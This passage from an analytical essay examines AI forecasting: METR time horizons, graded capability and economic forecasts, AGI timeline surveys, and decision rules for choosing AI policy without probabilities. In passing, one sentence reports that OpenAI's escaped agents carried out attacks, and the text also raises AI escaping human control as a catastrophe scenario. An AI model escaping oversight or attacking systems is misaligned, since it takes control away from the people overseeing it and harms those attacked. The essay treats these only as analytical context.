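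The record also suffers from survivor bias, because only people whose civilisation survived can compile it. Historians would find no fatal technology in their past whether *p* was tiny or large. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record for this. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Our survival may likewise be evidence that past technologies were safe, but the next one may differ from them.

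Some technologies caused harm without destroying civilisation. Lipsey says that bronze weapons let large armies surround and destroy small ones with few losses, which made empires possible and began the era of organised warfare. Villagers in Mesopotamia would have had good reason to fear bronze, even if their distant descendants benefited from it.

The right comparison depends on what we want to predict. Steam and electricity are useful comparisons for jobs, because they also made a kind of work much cheaper. For misuse of AI by terrorists, weapons and laboratory pathogens are closer. No past technology closely matches a system that escapes human control, so counting past cases can't settle Alexander's question of whether AI is more like the printing press or a rival species.

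### Whether AI is another general-purpose technology

AI plausibly has all three marks of a general-purpose technology, and gradualist economists expect it to spread as earlier ones did. *AI anxiety*, an issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives several reasons. Firms must rebuild their data systems, procedures and training before they gain much, and these investments can lower measured output at first. As some services become cheap, people spend more of their money on work that machines can't easily do, such as personal care. The slowest parts of a process also limit its overall speed. If AI instantly did the tasks that take up 60 percent of a project's time, the other 40 percent would remain, so the project would go only two and a half times as fast. Another issue, *The pause before the gale*, predicts large gains eventually, after a slow and mixed transition.

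This kind of reasoning has worked before. In 1996 Rosenberg used the history of electricity to suggest that the main benefits of the computer might still lie ahead, and American productivity growth did rise in the following decade. Soete had doubted the comparison because computing was becoming cheaper so fast that it ought to spread much sooner than the dynamo. His objection applies to AI too, since the definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't include how long it takes to spread.

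The case that AI differs in kind starts from the fact that a dynamo can't carry out research or act without somebody to direct it. Factories waited decades for people to work out how to use electric motors well. If AI systems could make the complementary inventions themselves, much of that delay might disappear. Faster, Please! reports a claim by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, that AI already helps build better versions of itself. Gradualists can answer that factories, power lines and clinical trials would still take time, but this answer is weaker for software. OpenAI's escaped agents, for example, didn't need a new factory to carry out their attacks.

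In *The Cognitive Revolution*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which profits if AI succeeds, rejects the idea that AI differs from earlier technologies. It argues that machines have outdone uniquely human skills before, since a stove now makes fire at the press of a button. But a stove can't help design its successors, as AI may. The essay also admits that the automobile would have been hard to predict in 1800, yet it promises that the AI revolution will leave the world "unrecognizably better".

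The essay's own figures are a reason for care. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose 46 percent, but real wages rose only 12 percent. Wages caught up after 1840, too late for many of the handloom weavers. The essay predicts that AI will bring about in perhaps five years a change that took forty during the Industrial Revolution.

How fast AI spreads therefore matters to both sides. If it spreads as slowly as electricity did, people will have time to correct mistakes, but governments will also have time to make and revise plans. If it spreads much faster, detailed plans will go out of date sooner, and the history of slow technologies will be weaker evidence that people can fix problems as they appear.

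## How well the course of AI has been forecast

The first premise of the argument against planning is that nobody can assign probabilities to the effects of advanced AI. Many people have done so, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts. They predicted AI's test scores much more accurately than its effects on the economy. Most forecasts of when general AI will arrive are still untested.

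### The length of task that AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of capability. It times human professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human professional, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length here measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

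METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is a quarter as long if β is 1.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Extrapolating a year beyond Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 19 hours at the slower rate and 92 hours at the faster one, so even a forecaster who trusted the trend completely would have had to decide which years to measure it over.

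METR's time horizons for individual models are less certain than the trend. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis in several ways and changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent each time. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

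Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By May 2026 the tests were almost too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

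METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, a computer can mark the results, and the people METR timed were new to the project. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

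In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 to 41 times as long. Naam accepts that an expert may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but the estimates would still be three or four times as long. His figures are a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do at work.

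### Forecasts of capability and what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

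The experts also gave a median date of 2030 for an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings, or 16 months even at the slower rate of one doubling every 196 days. So the median expert either expected progress to slow a great deal or didn't rely on the trend.

An earlier forecast was further off. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

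Other forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of 421 respondents to an AI Digest survey. Most of them had some experience in AI and expected it to advance quickly. The starting scores below include results for OpenAI's o3 model where available.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
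|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
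| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on most of the tests, but expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Comparing the test and revenue forecasts is a little unfair, because only the test scores have an upper limit. The forecasters also started from a revenue figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that with an up-to-date figure, even those who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

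The boldest set of forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, while the company's valuation and AI's contribution to research were behind. The review also reports an error in a graph the project had published. The 80 percent horizon, which is the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace the project's model actually implied.

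The writers graded their own predictions, and a simple average over them gives 75 percent instead of 65. Still, they made predictions specific enough to be proven wrong, which few people on either side of the planning debate have done.

Their verdict looked different by November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*.

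Few forecasters had expected this. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But outsiders can't check the new estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

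### Why a trend line doesn't show where it ends

Many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off. A common formula for this is the logistic curve

*y* = *K* ÷ (1 + *a*e^(−*rt*))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, *t* is time and *a* sets the starting point. While *y* is far below *K*, the curve is almost the same as the exponential (*K*/*a*)e^(*rt*). The data then reveal *r* and the ratio *K*/*a*, but they say very little about *K* itself.

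If time horizons eventually level off at 100 hours, then when they reach 5 hours they will be only 5 percent lower than they would have been with no ceiling, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that difference. In defending its exponential fit, METR similarly says that it has seen no slowing and that small changes in early data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

A forecaster therefore needs a reason beyond the line's good fit to expect the trend to continue or stop. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* argues that the fast growth since 2024 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. But AI that speeds up AI research could make the growth faster than exponential.

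People disagree about which force is stronger because they disagree about what caused the recent acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when companies can no longer increase their budgets so quickly.

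### Forecasts of when general AI will arrive

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Half the respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Lifland and his colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat under 50 percent.

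These forecasts are partly about different things. The institute's definition requires a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on the best human researchers. Such a system could exist years before AI outperformed lawyers and architects, so someone could expect it in 2027 and the panel's general AI much later without contradicting themselves.

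Forecasts can change with the wording of the question, even when the events should be nearly the same. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for machines that could take over every occupation it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

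Individual forecasters have also moved their forecasts both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks several who moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who then moved them earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. His reasons included new time horizons and how impressive he found one new model.

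On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for the first general AI moved from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 in early 2026, although AI models improved greatly in between. Even a sensible forecaster should expect some of this movement. If she thinks general AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year, her median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later with each year that general AI does not arrive. The Metaculus question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and better software engineering does little to bring that closer.

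To judge whether people can forecast something, we need to see how they score over many questions, compared with a simple rule such as extending the trend. No such record exists for the arrival of general AI, because it is a single event that hasn't happened. The wide spread of predicted dates doesn't prove that nobody can forecast it. Two people may give 10 and 90 percent for rain tomorrow, and one of them may have a far better record. Forecasters may also have different information, as METR and the public did about Anthropic. Agreement doesn't prove that a question is easy either, since superforecasters and experts agreed that the Olympiad gold medal was unlikely. The published probabilities for general AI might be well-founded or worthless, and we can't tell which from the spread between them.

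### Growth, adoption and jobs

Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gave one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on growth. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks in the American economy, that companies would find it worth using in 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it would cut their costs by 14.4 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 percent over a decade, then lowered this to 0.53 percent because the remaining tasks would be harder to automate. Goldman Sachs had estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, or about 16 percent in total.

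The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with other published figures and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. The dispute is therefore mainly about the inputs, and Acemoglu took his from studies of what AI could do by 2023. His estimate also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. If AI can now do a larger share of tasks, his formula gives a higher figure, so his estimate is more useful as a record of what a careful economist could justify in 2024 than as a forecast for today.

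Even counting the businesses that use AI is difficult. In 2025 about one American business in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services. Late that year the bureau began asking about use in any part of the business, and the figure rose to almost one in five. McKinsey reported 88 percent in 2025, but it asked managers, many at large companies, whether their organisation used AI anywhere. These figures are compatible, but a forecaster could choose whichever one supported her forecast.

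Studies of AI's effect on workers have reached different results. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found from American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on their pay or hours. Both results could be true, because an average over all ages can miss losses among the young, and American employers can dismiss people more easily than Danish ones. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI.

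The evidence on productivity is just as mixed, and people seem to be poor judges of how productive they are. In an experiment with early 2025 tools, METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI and others without. They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. When METR tried again with newer tools, the results leaned towards a speed-up, but many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. At Anthropic in 2026, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. By another estimate, the company's overall progress had only about doubled in speed, including whatever those users gained.

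Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, offers an explanation for why the effects are so much harder to forecast. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he separates four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He suggests that companies may write their own programs instead of buying them, but admits that this is speculation. His estimate of decades is itself a forecast, based on a comparison with electricity, and he allows that AI able to improve itself could break the pattern.

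Forecasters who knew AI's capabilities in advance might still be unable to predict their effects on society. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the consequences of several hypothetical test results. METR reports that significant disagreement remains about what such results would mean for society.

### Uncertainty about AI in the news

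In *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, published by Britain's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), the economist Juan Reyes tries to measure how uncertain people feel about AI. He counts articles in leading American, British and other European news outlets that mention artificial intelligence, the economy and uncertainty together, or use related terms. His index, which covers January 2016 to April 2025, rose when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when governments introduced new AI rules late that year, and during a debate about AI costs and global competition in early 2025. It hardly moved during the Covid pandemic, when the usual measures of economic uncertainty rose sharply.

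News about AI often mixes uncertainty with optimism or pessimism about growth. Reyes therefore removes the part of the index that follows general coverage of AI and the economy, and uses what remains to estimate the effect of a sudden rise in uncertainty. After a typical rise, American share prices fall by about 1.1 percent. Wages fall by nearly 0.2 percent and do not recover during the period he studied. Hours worked fall by 0.15 percent and recover within about ten months, while employment hardly changes. He suggests that the possibility of automation weakens workers' bargaining power even before any jobs are automated.

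These effects are small and have wide margins of error, since Reyes reports 68 percent confidence bands where many researchers use 95 percent. The index measures what journalists write about, not what experts can predict, so even an article claiming that the uncertainty about AI and the economy was over would raise it. A high value can't support the premise that AI is unforecastable, though the study suggests that people act on their uncertainty before the technology has had much effect.

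### How much of the premise survives

The premise of radical uncertainty is false if it covers everything AI will do. Forecasts of the next year's test scores were mostly close, and the growth of time horizons held up under several kinds of reanalysis. Forecasters underestimated capabilities more often than they overestimated them, although *AI 2027* and the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were overestimates. A government preparing for the next generation of models has useful information about what they will be able to do.

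The premise of radical uncertainty is much stronger for growth, jobs and institutions than for AI capabilities. Economists who use the same formula make productivity forecasts that differ more than tenfold, and studies of AI's effects so far on young workers reach conflicting conclusions. Planning a national retraining scheme would require predicting which jobs will disappear and when, and nobody has shown that they can do that. But a rule requiring tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks requires only a forecast of capability over a year or two, which is the kind of forecast people have made best.

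## How to choose when there are no probabilities

A government may have no well-founded probabilities for what AI will do to jobs, growth or human survival, but it still has to adopt some policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in this position. Their recommendations depend on the options and on what each option would achieve, so uncertainty alone can't settle whether to favour adaptation or precaution on AI.

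### Five rules

The rules all start from the same kind of table, which gives a value for each action in each state. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a decision maker who knows which actions she can take and which states the world might be in, but not which state is the true one. As in Savage's theory, *u(a, s)* is how much she values the result of action *a* in state *s*, but unlike Savage's decision maker, she has no probabilities to weight these values with.

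One old answer is to treat all the states as equally likely. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, traces the idea to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed it in 1774. People call it the principle of insufficient reason, because she has no reason to think one state likelier than another. With *n* states, she picks the action with the highest average:

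A(a) = (1/n) × Σ u(a, s)

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a more cautious rule, called maximin, in 1950. She finds the worst result of each action and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. She therefore looks for the highest value of

M(a) = min over s of u(a, s)

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, published a rule in 1951 that leaves room for optimism. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) tells its history. It combines the best and worst results of each action, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the best:

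H(a) = α × max over s of u(a, s) + (1 − α) × min over s of u(a, s)

If α is 0, this is maximin.

Savage himself put forward minimax regret in 1951, before his theory of subjective probability. The regret of an action in a state is how far it falls short of the best available action in that state:

r(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

She finds the largest regret that each action could cause her, and picks the action for which this figure is smallest.

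The last rule is for somebody who has some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one set of figures. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, let her keep a whole set *C* of probability distributions. She works out the lowest expected value that each action has anywhere in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest:

V(a) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

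If *C* contains only one distribution, she maximises expected utility, as Savage recommended. If it contains every possible distribution, one of them puts all the probability on the worst state, and the rule becomes maximin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as though she followed this rule. One condition is that she never dislikes hedging between actions she values equally. With Ellsberg's urn, for example, she may value bets on black and yellow equally but prefer to choose between them by flipping a coin, because her chance of winning is then exactly one in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls.

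### Three policies towards AI

The payoffs in the next table are invented. Each payoff column is best read as a fact about AI that the policy doesn't change, such as how hard powerful systems are to control. In the catastrophic column, these systems are very hard to control, and slowing down loses less than proceeding because the checks catch most of the danger. The last four columns give the scores under four of the rules. Hurwicz's rule here puts a weight of 0.9 on the best result.

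| Policy | Benign | Disruptive | Catastrophic | Average | Worst | Hurwicz | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 40 | −200 | −20 | −200 | 70 | 190 |
| Slow with checks | 70 | 45 | −40 | 25 | −40 | 59 | 30 |
| Halt | 10 | 10 | −10 | 3.3 | −10 | 8 | 90 |

Maximin picks halting, because its worst payoff is only −10. Hurwicz's rule picks proceeding. Equal weights and minimax regret both pick slowing. Minimax regret does so because slowing never falls more than 30 short of the best payoff in any column (100, 45 and −10), while halting could fall 90 short and proceeding 190.

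Three people could therefore agree on every payoff, admit that they know nothing about the odds, and still recommend three different policies. Hurwicz's rule alone can produce all three, depending on α: halting if α is below one third, slowing if it is between one third and about 0.84, and proceeding if it is higher. We could not determine the right α by learning more about AI, because α only expresses how optimistic the chooser is.

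Hurwicz's rule also ignores every result between the best and the worst. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a version that ranks each action's results from worst to best and gives each rank a weight. With weights of 0.5 on the worst, 0.3 on the middle and 0.2 on the best, slowing scores 7.5, halting 0 and proceeding −68. This version uses all the payoffs, but the chooser has to justify more weights.

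To apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, suppose she gives the disruptive case a probability of 30 percent and is unsure about the catastrophic one. If its probability is *c*, and the benign case gets the rest, the expected values are

- proceed: 82 − 300c
- slow with checks: 62.5 − 110c
- halt: 10 − 20c

All three fall as *c* rises, so only the highest *c* she allows affects the choice. If she thinks *c* lies between 1 and 5 percent, the rule picks proceeding. If her range is 1 to 20 percent, it picks slowing, and if her range is 1 to 60 percent, halting. The rule switches from proceeding to slowing when the top of the range passes about 10 percent.

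This has an advantage over arguing about α, because people can look for evidence about how likely a catastrophe might be. But the rule doesn't use the bottom of the range, so good evidence that the chance might be one in a million would not change the choice unless it also lowered the top.

Climate researchers already use some of these rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate with the economy, says that maximin and minimax regret help policymakers find strategies that depend least on their assumptions being correct. It describes minimax regret as the less conservative of the two. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes policies that are each ideal for one state of the world, calculates how each would perform in the others, and picks the policy with the smallest maximum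 regret. As its title indicates, this leads to faster cuts in emissions.

This work shows that people can plan without agreed probabilities. But climate researchers have models that give a payoff for each policy in each state, even though they disagree about which model is right. AI researchers have no models as well developed, so anyone who applies these rules to AI has to estimate many of the payoffs by judgement.

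### Dividing the outcomes differently

Suppose somebody splits the benign column into eight, according to which industry gains most from AI, and leaves the payoffs alone. Across the ten columns there are now, proceeding averages 64, slowing 56.5 and halting 8. The option with the best average switches from slowing to proceeding, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the catastrophic column is split into four instead, such as a plague, a war, a coup and a loss of control over machines, halting has the best average. Under equal weights, the choice therefore depends on how the scenarios are divided, which was Keynes's objection to calling all possibilities equally likely.

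Equal weighting was supposed to work without judgements about probability. It is sensible to object that eight benign columns are too many, because a benign outcome isn't eight times as likely as a catastrophe, but that objection is itself a judgement about probability.

Gustafsson accepts that equal weighting has this fault but argues that every plausible rule shares it. His proof uses three actions:

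| Action | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

States 2a and 2b were originally a single state, 2. Before the split, A paid 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while B paid 1 and 2, so somebody with no idea of the odds should value them equally. If splitting a state makes no difference, she should still value A and B equally in this table. She should also value B and C equally, because they differ only in that their payoffs in states 1 and 2b are swapped. It follows that A is as good as C. But C must be better than A, because it pays more in state 2a and the same in the other states.

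We have to reject at least one of the proof's assumptions. The proof also assumes that adding C to the list doesn't change how A compares with B, and that two actions are equally good if each is as good as a third. Gustafsson thinks both are harder to reject than the idea that splitting never matters.

Splits don't affect maximin, but it gives A and C the same score because their worst results are equal. Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret also rank A and C equally here. All three rules therefore avoid the problem with splitting only by failing to recommend an action that is plainly better.

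Gustafsson considers counting two states as different only if some possible action would have different results in them. He admits that this would probably greatly increase the number of states. For AI, it would mean thinking of every action anyone could take, which is no easier than forecasting.

### Changing the alternatives

In the first table, a country can halt, and slowing down avoids most of the loss in a catastrophe. Cowen would reject both assumptions, since he thinks that stasis isn't an option and that rivals would carry on. A table representing his view would omit halting and give slowing a value of −210 in the catastrophic column, because a rival would cause the disaster anyway and the slower country would face it with weaker technology.

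| Policy | Benign | Disruptive | Catastrophic | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 40 | −200 | −20 | −200 | 5 |
| Slow with checks | 70 | 45 | −210 | −31.7 | −210 | 30 |

Proceeding is now the best choice under equal weights, maximin, minimax regret, and Hurwicz's rule for any α. The odds are just as unknown as before and the assumptions about AI are no more optimistic, so this result comes from the claim about the alternatives rather than from the uncertainty.

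Both changes to the table matter. If halting were still available with its old payoffs, it would be the best choice under all three rules. But someone who believes that rivals would carry on can't keep the −10 for halting, because a country that halts alone faces the same rivals.

A slowdown doesn't have to be very effective to be the better choice under these rules. With only these two policies, slowing is better under maximin if its payoff in a catastrophe is above −200, under equal weights if it is above −175, and under minimax regret if it is above −170. If slowing down reduced the loss in a catastrophe from 200 to 150, it would be the better choice under all three. A treaty that rivals joined might achieve this even if a slowdown by one country didn't. As with Cowen's *p* − *q*, the two sides need to argue about what rivals would do and whether safety researchers would use the extra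 time well.

Uncertainty does not always favor precaution. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) studies policies such as taxes and caps on low-quality content, using a rule like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and concludes that the best policy under Knightian uncertainty is "inherently more precautionary". This may be true of the policies in its model, but in the table without halting, with the probability of disruption still at 30 percent, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule picks proceeding however high the chance of catastrophe might be. Uncertainty does not always favor letting AI develop freely either, as the first table shows.

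### The trouble with looking only at the worst case

Maximin was popular among theorists for about a decade from the mid-1940s, until they noticed that following it could lead to strange choices. The best-known example is in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975), a review of the philosopher John Rawls, who had based a theory of justice on the rule. A person in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the better job. Harsanyi wrote that someone who took the rule seriously could never even cross a street.

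Defenders of maximin can answer that accident records give us the odds of a plane crash, and that they recommend the rule only when the odds are unknown. Harsanyi wouldn't have accepted this, because he thought a rational person assigns probabilities in both cases. He allowed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when maximising expected utility would lead to almost equally good ones.

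Harsanyi's example raises a further problem for maximin's defenders. For maximin to recommend the New York job, Harsanyi had to assume that she couldn't die if she stayed there. Without that assumption, death is the worst result of both jobs, and maximin ranks them equally. Likewise, if humanity might die out under every AI policy, whether from AI or from a plague that AI would have helped to stop, maximin ranks all the policies equally.

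Puppe and Schlag (2006) find that the conditions the mathematician John Milnor used to justify maximin in 1954 still lead to maximin when the possible payoffs in different states overlap. But if some states are worse than the others whatever anyone does, a person can ignore those states without violating the conditions. In the first AI table, every payoff in the catastrophic column is below every payoff in the other two. If the table includes every possible payoff, Milnor's conditions don't require a planner to choose by the worst case. This weakens the claim that logic requires maximin, though it doesn't make it wise to ignore a catastrophe.

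Maximin can also lead a planner to ignore evidence. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are now, but whose only evidence about a new policy is how they vote. Under maximin, she keeps the present policy even if 99 percent of people prefer the new one, because they might gain very little while the other 1 percent lose a lot. Under minimax regret, if average welfare is now 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, she picks the new policy once more than 60 percent prefer it.

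This bias towards the familiar is hard to turn into advice about AI, because letting companies carry on as they are is a familiar policy that may have very unfamiliar results.

### How regret depends on the list of options

Minimax regret gives more moderate recommendations, but its ranking of two policies can change when a third is added. Suppose we add a crash programme to the first AI table, with payoffs of 300, 40 and −400. The best benign payoff rises from 100 to 300, so the regret of every other policy in that column rises by 200. The largest regrets become 200 for proceeding, 230 for slowing, 290 for halting and 390 for the crash programme. The rule rejects the crash programme, as most people would, but it now ranks proceeding above slowing.

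A defender could say this is reasonable, because regret measures what a person gives up, and she gives up more when better results are possible. This is a fair answer when the new option is a real one. But people can also change the recommendation by adding proposals they don't expect anyone to adopt. Before using the rule, a government would have to decide which policies are feasible, and the feasibility of a halt or a treaty is one of the main disputes.

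### Abandoned plans and unwanted information

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule has a different weakness when somebody has to choose more than once. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, give several examples, which also work with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a player will get $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the organiser will tell her so and let her bet on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw she plans to bet on black, because 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, which makes her chance of winning exactly two thirds.

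Then she hears that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red is now at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero. Under the rule she should bet on red, so she abandons her plan although nothing unexpected has happened.

If she foresees this, she will want to bet before hearing anything. The rule values the plan to bet on black at about $67 and the plan to bet on red at about $33, so she would pay almost $33 to avoid free information. She could instead force herself to stick to the plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that her bet would then depend on things that no longer matter. If she had to pay in advance for the chance to win on yellow, she would bet on black if she had paid and on red if she had not, even though yellow is impossible by the time she bets. They think a rational person would find such choices embarrassing. They do not discuss minimax regret.

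Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad*. He agrees that it is irrational to drift into a plan that is worse than another available plan in every state, but he thinks a person who knows she will change her mind can sensibly give up some information to commit herself. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can't always both stick to her plans and judge each choice only by what may still happen, and he thinks which of these she gives up is a matter of preference.

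Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the appeal to commitment. They say a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes because he can't reason away his craving, whereas a person can reconsider how she thinks about uncertainty. This seems right if her dislike of unknown odds is only a habit, but it doesn't answer someone who has reconsidered and still dislikes unknown odds.

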